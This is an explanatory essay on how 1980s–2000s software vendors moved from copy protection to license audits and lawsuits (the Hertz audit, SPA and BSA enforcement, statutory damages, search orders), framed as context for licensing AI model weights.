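# License audits and lawsuits as a deterrent to corporate software piracy, and what they imply for AI model weights

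## Why did business software vendors replace copy protection with audits?

Software piracy is copying or using a computer program without its owner's permission. In the early 1980s, many companies that sold business programs for personal computers tried to prevent it with copy protection, technical locks that kept buyers from duplicating the disk. The biggest of these companies gave up the locks in 1986 and 1987. From 1988, a trade association acting for them demanded license audits, which compared what a firm had installed with what it had paid for, and backed the demands with the threat of a lawsuit. Some people who ran the campaign credit it with getting American companies to pay for programs that anyone in the office could have copied in a minute.

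Developers of AI models face a similar choice between copy protection and audits. A model's weights are the numbers learned in training, and they are enough to run the model with a modest amount of code. Some customers want to run a model on their own machines (on-premises deployment), and a customer who has the weights can copy them like any other file. Contracts, audits and lawsuits may have restrained software buyers, and how far they could restrain that customer depends partly on why.

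### What a license permits

A license is permission to use software on stated terms, such as a number of machines, users or processors. The idea is older than the personal computer. *Publishers vs. Pirates*, a 1980s explainer by Edlin, who designed a word processor and sold it without copy protection, traced it to the years when an airline might pay six figures to run a reservations program on one computer in one place. Enforcement was easy then because the vendor had few customers, each worth suing, and its field engineers often knew what was running on the machine.

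Personal computer software vendors used the same kind of license for boxed programs sold by the thousand, and put the terms under the plastic wrapping. Thomas (1993), in *A Chat with the SPA*, a summary of interviews with the staff of the Software Publishers Association, listed the terms for Microsoft's DOS 5.0 operating system. Microsoft kept ownership of the program. The buyer could install it on one disk and make one backup, but could not take the code apart or keep any copies after passing the program on. Lawyers disagreed about whether tearing the wrapper amounted to signing a contract. Hornik (1994), in *Combating Software Piracy*, a law journal article, cited this uncertainty as a main reason vendors relied on copyright law when they pursued violators.

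The word "piracy" covers very different ways of breaking these terms. A counterfeiter duplicates a program and sells the copies as genuine; Hornik cites a 1992 case in which Microsoft seized 150,000 counterfeit copies of DOS, with a street value above $9 million. A cracked copy is one that someone has altered, or runs with a forged key, so that it works without a license. Under-licensing is more ordinary, and occurs when a firm that is otherwise a paying customer uses more copies or capacity than it bought. Oscar Schachter, a lawyer who advised small companies in the early 1990s, described the usual case as an office with one copy each of two word processors and a spreadsheet, and perhaps ten people using them. He was speaking at the Computer History Museum's *PC Software Workshop* (2004), a recorded discussion among industry veterans.

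Unlike a counterfeiter, an under-licensed firm has a known name and address, purchase records, assets, and a reason to keep buying from the same vendor. It may also not know that it is breaching its license. Audits made sense against this kind of infringer, but vendors adopted them only after trying to make copying physically difficult.

### How the locks worked, and whom they hurt

The copy protection on Lotus 1-2-3, the leading spreadsheet program of the mid-1980s, relied on a limitation of ordinary disk drives. According to OS/2 Museum, a site on the history of PC software, the factory wrote one track of the installation disk with deliberately invalid sectors. A standard drive controller writes a correct checksum with every sector, so it could detect the fault but not reproduce it. The installation program checked for the fault and stopped if it was missing. Other schemes used a hardware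 key, a small device that had to be plugged into the computer while the program ran. Edlin recalled one that plugged into the cassette jack on IBM's first PCs, a jack that IBM left off its newer models.

Determined copiers got past these schemes. Edlin described commercial programs that replaced the code that checked for the fault, so that the check always passed, and circuit boards that captured a running program from memory. The schemes still inconvenienced paying customers, in part by making it harder to copy for good reasons, such as keeping a backup in case of spilled coffee.

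Copy protection sometimes destroyed the disks customers had bought. Dan Bricklin, co-creator of the early spreadsheet VisiCalc, told the workshop that under his company's first scheme, the program tried to write over the disk it was running from. A protective tab on genuine disks was supposed to block the writing, so that only pirated copies would erase themselves. But Apple had not checked the switch in its drives that sensed the tab. Some drives wrote anyway, and genuine disks stopped working after a while.

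Borland's prices for Sidekick, a desk-accessory program, are rare evidence of what buyers would pay to avoid copy protection. Early in 1985 Borland advertised the protected version at $55 and the unprotected one at $85, as the retrospective *Computer Chronicles Revisited 29* notes, and only the unprotected one ran on IBM's PCjr. Borland evidently expected some customers to pay $30 more for a version without copy protection. The higher price may also have covered sales that Borland expected to lose to copying.

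Copy protection also cost vendors money in telephone support, and Bricklin understood that they dropped it partly because the calls it generated cost more than it was worth. The Los Angeles Times' *Ashton-Tate Ends Copy Protection*, from August 1986, partly supports him. It reported that the codes had mostly failed to deter copying and had made programs harder to use. It also reported that free telephone support was reducing software makers' profits, but it attributed this to growing numbers of customers and products, without singling out copy protection. Ashton-Tate, which made the database program dBASE, announced on the same day that it would remove protection from all its products (Ashton-Tate, 1986) and launch a new support program that corporate customers would pay for. The newspaper interpreted this as a young industry adopting the practices of the mainframe business, where support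 was a source of income.

Bricklin also made the stronger claim that sales of every product rose once its vendor removed protection, and that protection had not prevented piracy. He gave no figures, and the market was growing so fast that sales would probably have risen anyway. Ashton-Tate's revenue climbed 78 percent in the year to July 1986, while its programs were still copy-protected. His recollection does support the weaker claim that sales did not visibly collapse after vendors removed protection.

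### Lotus and the Defense Department story

Lotus kept copy protection longer than the other large vendors. In August 1986 it let about 400 of its biggest customers remove the codes from programs they already had, and in September 1987 it announced that the next versions of 1-2-3 and Symphony, its integrated office package, would ship without protection.

There is some dispute about why vendors gave up copy protection. One speaker at the 2004 workshop, whom the transcript does not identify, had heard that the Department of Defense told Lotus during a large procurement that it would not buy copy-protected software. In this account, Lotus had to comply because rivals were ready to supply an unprotected spreadsheet. The speaker said he wished a historian would double-check the story.

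Pressure from large buyers in general seems well supported, but the evidence that a single Defense Department purchase led Lotus to drop copy protection is thin. InfoWorld (1987) reported Lotus's decision on its front page without mentioning the Defense Department. It quoted an analyst who pointed to competition from Microsoft's Excel for the PC and Borland's Quattro, two unprotected products about to be released, and from a cheaper 1-2-3 rival that was dropping its own protection. The president of a Washington users' group credited customers' complaints. Other accounts of the government's role come from collectors of old software, long after the event. Joe (2003), a contributor to a collectors' mailing list, wrote that Lotus had lost a large government contract over protection. A post in the forum thread *Unusual copies of Lotus 1-2-3 2.01?* states that Lotus sold an unprotected "government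 edition" of an earlier version because of government purchasing policy. If that is right, the government did object to copy protection, but Lotus had found a way to satisfy it without removing protection for everyone else.

InfoWorld reported that some corporate computer managers were sorry to see copy protection go. An executive at Bank of New England feared that "sloppy" employees would copy a legal disk when they should have bought another, and said that protection helped her control something otherwise uncontrollable. A manager at Eaton Corporation, a manufacturer, had to keep track of several thousand copies of Lotus programs, which was harder once anyone could duplicate them. Copy protection had therefore helped customers keep track of their software. Once it was gone, a large firm could fall out of compliance without anyone in charge deciding to, and nobody outside would know unless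 someone counted the copies.

### Who would sue a customer?

For some years the industry mostly asked people not to copy software. *Quick, Illegal, and Wrong* (Edwards, 2012) reproduces a 1985 advertisement by the Association of Data Processing Service Organizations (ADAPSO), the older trade body for computer services and software. In it, ADAPSO told office workers who would never shoplift that copying a program was illegal and wrong.

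ADAPSO went no further than that because its members had conflicting interests. Luanne Johnson, a software historian, told the workshop that the association's software section once found a clear violation and wanted to sue. But the violator was a major customer of members in another section, the systems integrators, which assemble and install computer systems for large companies, so the association decided against it.

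Vendors acting alone or in small groups were more willing to sue, though their targets were businesses that made money from copying, so they did not risk losing customers. In December 1986 Ashton-Tate (1986) announced a suit in British Columbia, with Lotus, Microsoft and four other publishers as co-plaintiffs, against a Vancouver firm that allegedly copied programs and rented them out for $15.

The Software Publishers Association (SPA) had fewer such ties. Ken Wasch, a lawyer at the US Department of Energy, founded it in 1984 for companies that published personal computer software. Its first members made games and educational programs, and the large business software vendors joined only in 1987. By Wasch's account, SPA was "a paper tiger" on piracy for its first four years, running a few advertisements and a hotline that hardly rang. Members had paid into a separate Copyright Protection Fund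 in 1985, but the fund filed its first lawsuit only in March 1988, against The Clone Store, a California computer dealer that settled for $10,000.

### The Hertz audit

SPA turned to corporate customers the same year. Wasch told the story at the 2004 workshop, saying enough time had passed that the nondisclosure terms wouldn't get him into much trouble. No other witness has confirmed the details.

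SPA had received a report about software at the Oklahoma City offices of Hertz, the car rental company. Wasch wrote to Hertz's general counsel demanding an immediate audit of every computer, and asked the company to gather its purchase records and supply staff to do the counting. The two lawyers met one night, reached an agreement, and went to the offices together. Hertz had about 500 computers there. With the purchase records on hand, 40 to 50 employees in teams of three or four went from machine to machine noting what they found. Wasch said SPA had been lucky to pick a very well-organized company.

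Hertz was to pay a penalty equal to the manufacturer's suggested retail price of each unlicensed copy. If it had licenses for 20 copies of the WordPerfect word processor and the teams found 40, it would pay the price of 20. The count of installed programs kept growing through the night, and at about two in the morning the general counsel took Wasch aside and offered $70,000 to stop counting and close the case. Wasch, who had never done this before and had no idea what the total would be, refused. The teams finished the audit, and Hertz settled for about $30,000, as Wasch remembered it. About 96 percent of its software turned out to be licensed.

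The recalled numbers are roughly consistent. Lotus 1-2-3 sold for $495, so $30,000 would buy about 60 copies. If those were 4 percent of the total, Hertz had about 1,500 programs on its machines, or three per computer. The gap between the offer and the settlement matters more than either figure. A careful company with its records in order was willing to pay more than twice what it turned out to owe, because nobody there knew how far out of compliance it was until the teams finished.

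SPA had no authority of its own over Hertz, so a historian at the workshop asked why the company had not refused. Wasch answered that Hertz knew he was acting for Microsoft, WordPerfect, Ashton-Tate and Lotus, and believed that they would sue. Only the owner of a copyright, or someone the owner has authorized, can bring such a case. Wasch said he had heard the same reply ever since: "Don't sue us. We'll pay for the licenses and pay you the penalty."

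That reply describes two payments, and SPA soon made both standard. By 1992 its written terms required a company to print the directory of each machine while an SPA representative watched, then check the results against its purchase records. The company agreed in advance to pay the retail price of every illegal copy, destroy those copies, and buy legitimate ones. A firm with 20 unlicensed copies of a $495 program would pay $9,900 as a penalty and another $9,900 for replacements. Thomas reported that critics called this a double penalty and complained that it forced companies to buy programs they may not have needed or known they had. SPA's supporters answered that a firm that felt wronged could let the matter go to court.

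### Two associations, one source of money

By January 1986, Ashton-Tate was working with the US Department of Commerce on foreign copying, which it said cost American software companies hundreds of millions of dollars (Ashton-Tate, 1986). In 1988 Microsoft, Aldus, Lotus, WordPerfect and Ashton-Tate founded a separate organization, the Business Software Alliance (BSA), to fight copying outside the United States, while SPA would handle copying within it.

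The division did not last, partly because audits of American companies brought in money while foreign enforcement cost money. The large vendors, which belonged to both groups, told Wasch to pass some of SPA's earnings to BSA. He said that he handed over well over $1 million and resented it, since SPA also represented many small publishers with other interests. A merger in 1990 existed mostly on paper. In July 1992 BSA began enforcement inside the United States, and soon afterwards, Hornik reports, the seven largest publishers withdrew SPA's authority to act for them. BSA later became the better known of the two.

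SPA's domestic program reached its recorded peak in 1992. According to the association's announcement, reprinted in *SPA has Banner Year* (Meyer, 1993), it acted against 747 organizations that year through 529 cease-and-desist letters and 218 audits and lawsuits, and payments totaled $3.9 million. The Christian Science Monitor's *Record Number of Software Pirates Hooked in 1992* (1993) reported the same totals. Companies accounted for 95 percent of the audits and lawsuits. One unnamed firm paid nearly $500,000 in a case involving 66 publishers' programs.

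| Year | Audits and lawsuits | Cease-and-desist letters | Payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 218 | 529 | $3.9 million |
| 1993 | 245 | 332 | $3.6 million |

The 1993 row comes from Hornik, who also gives 75 audit letters for 1991. All of these are SPA's own counts. The average payment in 1992 was about $18,000, a minor expense for a large company but a serious one for a small company. Payments exceeded the $2.86 million that SPA budgeted for the whole copyright fund in fiscal 1993, so they covered the videos and brochures as well as enforcement. The money recovered was about a third of one percent of the $1.2 billion that SPA said the industry had lost to illegal copying in the United States in 1991, so any large benefit to vendors would have come from the program's effect on firms that were never audited.

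### Bricklin's thesis

At the workshop, Bricklin said that the campaign had gotten companies used to buying software and using it legally, so vendors did not have to go back to the technical barriers they had tried first. He thought the entertainment industry should learn from this. He had argued much the same in *The Software Police vs. the CD Lawyers* (Bricklin, 2000), an essay written during the fight over the music-sharing service Napster. There he called the campaign effective and said that piracy in American corporations had slowed substantially.

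Bricklin and Wasch both had a stake in that conclusion. Bricklin had sat on SPA's board and sold software himself, and Wasch founded and ran the association, whose copyright fund depended on settlements. They were also recalling some events from sixteen years earlier. Wasch put SPA's best year at perhaps $3.5 million, which is less than SPA's own announcement claimed for 1992.

The order of events limits what their thesis can explain. Ashton-Tate dropped copy protection two years before Hertz, and Lotus announced that it would do the same the autumn before SPA filed its first suit. Fear of audits therefore cannot have persuaded vendors that it was safe to unlock their products. They did so because of pressure from competitors and annoyed customers. At most, audits kept copy protection from returning by making unprotected software profitable enough that vendors didn't need it.

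Other factors could also have reduced corporate piracy, and speakers at the workshop suggested several. One thought the price was fair, since 1-2-3 was worth $495 to a company that had never had a spreadsheet. Burt Grad, who had worked in the mainframe business, said that even in the mainframe era large companies had rarely stolen software on purpose, and almost always put things right once the matter reached someone senior enough. Online subscriptions would later give vendors another way to tie use to payment. The most awkward alternative explanation came from Wasch himself. He believed that by 2004 less than 20 percent of the software in American corporations was illegal, but said honesty was only part of the reason, because the main applications now came with the machines.

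## What could a court make an unlicensed firm pay?

If a company ignored one of Wasch's letters and the software's owners sued, the amount it could lose depended on federal copyright law, which ties awards only loosely to the software's price.

Suppose a firm has 50 unlicensed copies spread over three programs that sell for $600 a copy. Licenses would have cost $30,000. If the owners sued and proved that the firm had copied willfully, a court could award up to $150,000 for each program, or $450,000 in all, though courts rarely award that much.

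### Copying without permission

Under the U.S. Code's *Copyright Infringement and Remedies* (2010), anyone who violates a copyright owner's exclusive rights, which include making copies, is an infringer. Installing a program on a second computer makes a copy. A firm that didn't intend to infringe still infringes, though its intentions affect the size of the award. In *Beware of the Watchdog*, a guide for lawyers whose clients had heard from BSA, Sprague and Fish (2005) listed only two things BSA had to prove: that its member owned the copyright and that the firm had unauthorized copies. The owner has three years to sue after the claim arises.

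A copyright claim doesn't depend on the old question of whether tearing open the plastic wrapper on a software package forms a contract. Such a contract typically allows only one installation, and without a contract the buyer still has no permission for a second, because copyright law lets the owner of a copy make only the copies needed to run the program and a backup.

The claim requires a copyright in the thing copied. In 1994 Hornik called copyright protection for software firmly established. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, doubt that copyright protects model weights. If they are right, a developer would have no copyright remedies.

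### Actual damages and statutory damages

The U.S. Code's *Copyrights* (2024) lets the copyright owner choose between two ways of calculating the award at any time before final judgment.

One measure is actual damages, the money the owner lost, plus any profits the infringer made from the infringement. To recover profits, the owner only has to prove the infringer's gross revenue. The infringer then has to prove its expenses and show which profits came from something else. The profits rule works well against a counterfeiter, whose revenue comes from selling the copies, but badly against a furniture maker that used an unlicensed spreadsheet, since hardly any of its revenue can be traced to the spreadsheet.

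Lost sales are also hard to prove. Hornik pointed out that offices often shared a program because they couldn't afford enough copies, and that employees copied games and screen savers they would never have bought. In the example, the owners' lost sales reach the maximum of $30,000 only if the firm would have bought all 50 copies at full price.

Actual damages alone would give the firm little reason to buy licenses before it was caught. It would pay $30,000 if it lost a lawsuit and nothing otherwise. If its chance of being successfully sued were one in ten, the award would have to be $300,000 for copying to cost as much, on average, as buying.

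The other measure, statutory damages, can produce awards of that size. A court may award them for each infringed work without proof of actual loss. The ordinary range is $750 to $30,000 per work, "as the court considers just." If the owner proves that the infringement was willful, the court may award up to $150,000 per work. If the infringer proves that it had no reason to think it was infringing, the court may award as little as $200.

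Congress has raised these sums twice since it passed the Copyright Act in 1976:

| Suits covered | Ordinary range per title | Willful ceiling per title | Willful ceiling for three titles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying before March 1989 | $250 to $10,000 | $50,000 | $150,000 |
| Later copying, suit filed before December 9, 1999 | $500 to $20,000 | $100,000 | $300,000 |
| Suit filed since December 9, 1999 | $750 to $30,000 | $150,000 | $450,000 |

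The lowest sums applied when Wasch audited Hertz in 1988 on behalf of four vendors. If Hertz had unlicensed copies of one title from each, a court could have awarded up to $40,000 for ordinary infringement and up to $200,000 for willful infringement. Hertz's lawyer offered $70,000 to stop the audit. That amount is between the two maximums, so the offer was not obviously made in panic.

### Why the award goes by title

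A court sets statutory damages for each work the firm copied, however many copies it made. The House Report on the 1976 Act, reprinted in the U.S. Code, says one infringer owes a single amount for one work "no matter how many acts of infringement are involved." One aim of the statutory damages section was to avoid the "artificial or overly technical awards" that courts sometimes made under the older law. A court can still penalize heavy copying by choosing a higher amount within the statutory range.

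Because awards are counted by title, the ceiling depends on the number of programs copied rather than the number of copies. For the 50 copies in the example, it would be $150,000 if all were of one program and $1.5 million if they were spread over ten, though the unpaid licenses would cost $30,000 either way. A small office with one unlicensed copy of each of ten programs owes $6,000 for licenses, but the ordinary minimum award against it is $7,500.

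Statutory damages are no longer better for the owner when the copying is on a large scale. With three titles at $600 a copy, 750 missing licenses would cost $450,000. Beyond that, an owner who could prove its losses would do better with actual damages.

All the parts of a compilation count as one work, so if the vendor sold the three programs together as an office suite, the firm could argue that it had infringed only one work and that the ceiling was $150,000.

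### Registration and legal fees

An owner can claim statutory damages and legal fees only if it registered the copyright with the Copyright Office before the firm began copying the program, or within three months of publishing it. An owner that registered later can still get a court order to stop the copying, its actual damages and the firm's profits. According to the House Report, in notes to the U.S. Code's *Copyrights*, the rule is meant to encourage registration. Congress had stopped requiring owners to register but still wanted them to, so that the public would have a record.

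If the owner of one program in the example had registered too late, the ceiling would fall to $300,000, plus any losses that owner could prove. Registering each release is a small routine expense for a large vendor, but a small publisher that forgot to register might have a claim worth less than the cost of the lawsuit.

Legal fees matter most in a case this size, because a federal lawsuit over $30,000 of software can easily cost more than $30,000. In the United States each side usually pays its own lawyers, but a court in a copyright case may order the loser to pay the winner's reasonable fees. A vendor that sued on a bad tip could therefore have to pay the firm's lawyers.

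### Why courts stop short of the ceiling

The $450,000 figure assumes that the owner proves willfulness on all three titles and that the court awards the maximum for each. The statute doesn't define "willful." Sprague and Fish reported that several appeals courts counted an infringer as willful if it knew, or should have known, that it was infringing, or recklessly disregarded the owner's rights. An office that lost track of its installations might fall outside that definition, but it would find it much harder to claim ignorance if it kept using the copies after receiving a letter that named the programs.

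Courts also have reasons to keep the award in some proportion to the loss. Revision Legal's *Statutory Damages Under Copyright Law*, a law firm's explainer, quotes a 1992 appeals ruling that a court may consider the expenses the infringer saved, the profits it made, the revenue the owner lost, and the infringer's state of mind. In the example, the saved expenses and the lost revenue are about $30,000 each. A court that wanted to punish the firm might triple the unpaid fees and award $90,000, which is also the most it could award for three titles without a finding of willfulness. Since a Supreme Court ruling in 1998, either side can ask a jury to set the amount, which makes the outcome less predictable.

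Hornik reported that nearly every corporate piracy suit filed by 1994 had settled, for a sum between the market value of the software and the statutory damages. The statutory maximum mattered mainly as the upper end of the range in which the two sides bargained.

### Conditions and covenants

A vendor whose customer breaks a license term may be able to sue for infringement, breach of contract, or both. Contract damages normally cover the vendor's loss from the breach. They don't include statutory damages, and they include legal fees only if the contract or some other law provides for them. The same $30,000 of unpaid use can therefore support a contract claim for about $30,000 or an infringement claim for many times that.

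According to Google's guide to open source licensing, someone who grants a nonexclusive license generally gives up the right to sue the licensee for infringement, and can sue only for breach of contract, unless the licensee acts outside the scope of the license. A condition limits that scope because the licensee has permission only while it meets the condition. A covenant is a promise to do something or refrain from it. A licensee that breaks a covenant owes damages but still has permission to use the software.

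The Ninth Circuit relied on this distinction to decide *MDY Industries, LLC v. Blizzard Entertainment, Inc* (2010). Blizzard's terms for its online game World of Warcraft banned bots, programs that play the game while the player is away, and MDY sold one. According to the law firm Reed Smith (2010), Blizzard argued that players who used a bot lost their license, so each copy of the game that their computers loaded into memory infringed its copyright, and MDY was liable for contributing to the infringement.

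The court disagreed. The ban appeared under the heading "Limitations on Your Use of the Service," but nothing in that section made the license depend on obeying it, so the ban was a covenant. Because a computer has to copy a program into memory to run it, the court worried that a contrary ruling would let a software company turn any conduct it disliked into infringement. It also held that breaking a condition infringes copyright only if the breach involves one of the owner's exclusive rights, such as copying. In a footnote, it suggested that failure to pay might be an exception.

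In *Jacobsen v. Katzer*, two years earlier, a different appeals court reached the opposite result on an open source license for model railroad software. That license allowed people to copy and modify the code "provided that" they kept certain notices, and the court read those words as a condition. The law firm InfoLawGroup's *Ninth Circuit Highlights the Importance of Well-Drafted Software Licenses* (2010) warned that the question of whether a term is a condition comes up regularly in software licenses and often causes trouble in lawsuits, and advised vendors to settle it when they write the license.

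Ordinary under-licensing is easy to classify, because installations beyond the licensed number are outside the license's scope and infringe. Other breaches are harder. A firm might install only the copies it paid for but let a subsidiary's staff use them, despite promising to restrict them to its own employees. If that promise is a covenant, the vendor can recover roughly the fee it would have charged the subsidiary. If it is a condition, and the subsidiary's use involves unauthorized copying, the vendor can ask for statutory damages. A promise to keep records or allow an audit looks more like a covenant, so refusing an audit would not by itself be infringement.

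### Seizing the evidence

A firm can delete unlicensed programs in minutes, so copyright owners sometimes went to court before the firm knew about the lawsuit. In the early 1990s, according to Hornik, the owner brought an informant's sworn statement and supporting evidence, such as sales records showing that the firm had bought fewer licenses than the informant had counted copies. Sometimes the evidence came from the vendor's telephone help line, when an employee had called and given the wrong registration number.

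The owner then asked for a temporary restraining order without notice to the firm. The judge considered whether the owner was likely to win, whether it would suffer harm that money couldn't repair, how the order would affect each side, and the public interest. Courts at the time presumed this harm once the owner showed it would probably win, so Hornik thought a reliable, corroborated tip would usually be enough. The order let the owner's representatives enter the firm's offices with federal marshals and audit its computers by force. If the judge insisted on giving notice, the firm had only 24 hours to respond.

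The presumption of harm has weakened since 2006, when the Supreme Court rejected near-automatic injunctions in patent cases and several appeals courts applied its reasoning to copyright. But Congress has expanded what courts can seize. In 1993 an appeals court ruled that the copyright statute covered infringing copies and the equipment for making them, but not business records. Since 2008 courts can also impound records of making, selling or receiving infringing goods, provided they keep the records in their custody and protect confidential information.

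According to Sprague and Fish, BSA's head of enforcement said that BSA had obtained raid orders in ten named states and several others but rarely used them against corporate customers. Their guide's example of a raid, at the Taiwan Trade Center in December 1997, involved six companies that investigators believed were trading in counterfeits. Sprague and Fish thought raids on ordinary American companies unlikely, because BSA regarded most of them as its members' customers and as unintentional infringers. Still, an under-licensed firm that ignored a letter had to allow for the possibility of a raid.

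### When copying is a crime

Willful infringement is a crime if the infringer does it for commercial advantage or private financial gain, or if the copies it makes or distributes within 180 days have a total retail value above $1,000. The U.S. Code's *Criminal infringement of a copyright* (2018) sets a prison term of up to five years for making or distributing, for gain, at least ten copies worth more than $2,500 in total within 180 days. The Justice Department's *Copyright Infringement Penalties* lists a maximum fine of $250,000 for an individual's first offense.

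The firm in the example could meet the numerical part of that test with its first ten copies, which would be worth $6,000. Prosecutors would still have to prove willfulness beyond a reasonable doubt, and under the statute evidence of copying isn't enough by itself to prove it. They seldom bring such cases. TRAC's *Criminal offenses*, a page from a project that collects federal enforcement records, showed nine convictions under the criminal copyright section for fiscal year 2026 as of August, so the realistic danger for an ordinary firm was the civil claim.

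### How a weak lock helps in court

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 gave vendors another claim, separate from infringement. Section 1201 forbids circumventing a technical measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work, as well as trade in tools for doing so. A measure meets that definition if, in normal operation, a user needs information or a process authorized by the owner, such as a license key, to get in, even if the measure is easy to break. In 2000 a federal court in New York rejected the argument that the encryption on DVDs was too weak to count.

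A software vendor could therefore benefit from a lock even if any competent programmer could remove it. Statutory damages under the 1998 law run from $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention. If all 50 copies in the example were cracked and a court counted each as a separate act, the firm would owe between $10,000 and $125,000 on top of the infringement award. The lock would also help prove willfulness, because people don't disable license checks by accident, and that could raise the ceiling on the infringement award from $90,000 to $450,000. Willful circumvention for commercial gain is also a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison for a first offense under the U.S. Code (2010).

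Blizzard lost its infringement claim against the bot maker MDY because the ban on bots was only a covenant. But MDY's bot had also evaded software that Blizzard used to detect bots, and the Ninth Circuit held MDY liable under section 1201 for part of the game, even though the players had not infringed Blizzard's copyright. Another appeals court had ruled in 2004 that a section 1201 claim needs some connection to infringement, so a vendor's chances depend partly on where it sues.

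Section 1201 gives vendors less help against under-licensing than against cracked copies. A firm that enters a genuine key on too many machines has not broken the copy protection, and several courts have held that using a valid password without permission is not circumvention.

### Britain and the European Union

English courts developed a civil search order in the 1970s, long known as an Anton Piller order after the case that established it. It requires the occupier to let the claimant's lawyers in to search for and copy evidence, supervised by an independent solicitor. The order doesn't allow forced entry, but an occupier who refuses to let the lawyers in is in contempt of court.

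UK courts award smaller sums than US courts. The UK has no statutory damages, and a court usually starts with the license fee the firm should have paid. It can add more if the infringement was flagrant, and the loser normally pays a large part of the winner's legal costs. The firm in the example would face a claim of about $30,000, plus legal costs and any additional damages.

The EU's 2004 directive on enforcing intellectual property rights also requires member states to let courts order the seizure of evidence without first hearing the other side. It allows courts to set damages as a lump sum of at least the unpaid fee. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice accepted a Polish rule that let owners claim twice the fee, or $60,000 in the example. In 2019 it ruled that breaking a license term that protects the owner's rights in a program counts as infringement under the directive, so the American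 distinction between conditions and covenants matters less in the EU.

Under British law, a director who causes a firm's infringement can share its liability, though the UK Supreme Court held in a 2024 trademark case that the director must have known the facts that made the act an infringement. If the firm's copying is criminal, a director who consented to it also commits the offense.

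## How did trade associations find unlicensed firms and make them settle?

A vendor could not use these remedies until it learned that a firm was copying its software, and under-licensing is rarely visible to outsiders. BSA and the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), as SPA has called itself since 1999, mostly learned of it from people who worked at the firms. Their lawyers then persuaded the firm to count its own copies and hand over the results.

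### From a tip to a letter

Suppose the firm in the example, which has 50 unlicensed copies of three $600 programs, lays off its computer technician, who then reports it to BSA. According to *How the BSA Nets Piracy Suspects*, a 2007 article in the trade magazine Redmond Channel Partner, BSA generally started from tips like this one. A vendor could also start a case, or support a tip, by pointing out that a company had bought suspiciously few licenses for its number of employees.

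SIIA checked its tips in much the same way. *Publishing Company Settles Software Suit With SIIA* (Barrett, 2008) reported that SIIA's investigators called member companies to ask how many licenses the firm named in a tip held, and read that firm's website and job advertisements. A firm that asked applicants for experience with a particular drafting program probably used that program.

If BSA pursued the tip, a law firm acting for it wrote to the company's management. The letter said that BSA suspected the company of using unlicensed software, mentioned penalties of up to $150,000 for each infringed title, and offered to settle out of court if the company did a self-audit, inspecting its own computers and reporting what it found.

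BSA also wrote to many firms that nobody had reported. According to eWeek's *Truce or Dare* (2001), it used commercial mailing lists to send 700,000 letters to businesses in five cities in July 2001. The letters gave recipients 30 days to buy any licenses they lacked and warned of penalties "totaling hundreds of thousands of dollars." Bob Kruger, BSA's vice president of enforcement, conceded that this was direct marketing and that the recipients were not under investigation. InformIT's *Software Auditing and License Management*, however, quotes someone whose company in Austin, Texas, took a similar letter in November 2000 as a warning of possible spot checks and a deadline of about three weeks to count its software and put its records in order.

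Radio advertisements ran alongside the letters. In one, Kruger told New York businesses that any of them with an unhappy current or former employee was "only one phone call away" from an investigation.

### Why firms audited themselves

Rob Scott, a lawyer who defends targeted firms, told Redmond Channel Partner that no target of the BSA is "legally obligated to cooperate." Kruger had told eWeek in 2001 that BSA's only authority was to ask a court, on behalf of its members, to order an audit. TorrentFreak's 2016 article *BSA Pays Disgruntled Employees to Rat on ‘Pirating’ Bosses* claims that contracts oblige firms to cooperate. That can be true if a firm's license has an audit clause, which lets the vendor check how the firm uses its software. But the firm would owe that duty to the vendor, and BSA's letters did not depend on it.

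Firms cooperated mainly because they had broken the law and a lawsuit could cost far more than a settlement. The technician could testify, and the vendors could produce their sales records. If the firm in the example lost, it could owe up to $450,000, plus legal fees. Deleting the programs wouldn't undo the past copying, and a firm that seemed likely to try it risked a raid. Like Hertz, most firms didn't know how many unlicensed copies they had, so they couldn't easily judge whether the threat was exaggerated.

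Peter Baruk, who had run SIIA's anti-piracy work before moving to a software vendor, told eWeek that a firm with all its licenses in order had no reason to answer a letter.

The threat of a lawsuit was credible even though the associations rarely sued. Wasch told the Computer History Museum workshop that his association filed one or two lawsuits a year and had taken only one case to trial in 15 years, against a Long Island business that rented out software. The association won, but the defendant went bankrupt and paid nothing. Keith Kupferschmid, who ran SIIA's enforcement in 2007, said it had between 200 and 250 cases pending and would "litigate maybe two of them." A firm that ignored the letter therefore had a good chance of hearing nothing more, but one that was sued could pay heavily. After failing to reach an out-of-court resolution with a group of Nevada engineering companies, BSA sued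 them in June 2008 on behalf of Autodesk, which makes drafting software. They settled that December for $205,000, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *BSA Settles Lawsuit Against Nevada-Based Engineering Company for $205,000*.

A self-audit gave BSA evidence it would otherwise have had to go to court to get. Defense lawyers called the request misleading because a firm that thought it was resolving a misunderstanding was documenting its own infringement. Scott and another defense lawyer, Tom Adolph, advised firms to have their own lawyers run the audit, since attorney-client privilege might then protect the findings. Those lawyers could tell the firm which licenses to buy, and Adolph thought BSA was unlikely to go to the expense of suing over past copying.

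Adolph also objected that the letters told firms not to buy licenses from the vendors concerned until the case was over, which sometimes took a year or two. During that time, the firm in the example would have to stop using the three programs or keep infringing. BSA had a reason to care about late purchases, since a license bought after the letter doesn't excuse earlier copying and could confuse the count. A cutoff date for receipts would have solved that problem while still letting firms buy licenses. The Redmond article includes no reply from BSA on this point, but BSA's enforcement director, Jenny Blank, did defend the raids. She said that BSA used them only when it feared a firm would destroy evidence, and that even then the two sides settled on a sum.

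### Receipts

Installed copies were easy to count because SIIA gave accused firms free software that listed every application on their machines. But the list didn't show which ones the firm had paid for, so the two sides argued mostly about receipts. In its 2001 letters, BSA told firms to have their purchase receipts ready. Terms.Law's *Unlicensed Software Audit Demand Letters* (2025) includes a checklist that starts with taking an inventory of the software and gathering the licenses, invoices and proofs of purchase.

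A self-audit required the firm to show that it had paid for its software, whereas in court, as Baruk pointed out, BSA would have had to prove its case. The firm had to pay for any copy it couldn't account for. Suppose the firm in the example had bought ten more copies years earlier from a computer shop that had since closed, and had lost the invoices. The vendors might have no record either, because a vendor that sells through dealers doesn't always know who the buyer was. Under SPA's old terms, the firm would pay another $12,000, half as a penalty and half for new licenses to replace the ones it already owned.

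Hertz was unusual in having every purchase record. Small firms were more likely to have bought software piecemeal and thrown away the paperwork, so the associations may have recorded some paid-for software as unlicensed.

### What the firm paid

Under SPA's terms from the early 1990s, the firm in the example would have paid a $30,000 penalty and another $30,000 for licenses, or $60,000 in all. That is less than the $90,000 maximum a court could award under the later statutory limits without finding that the infringement was willful.

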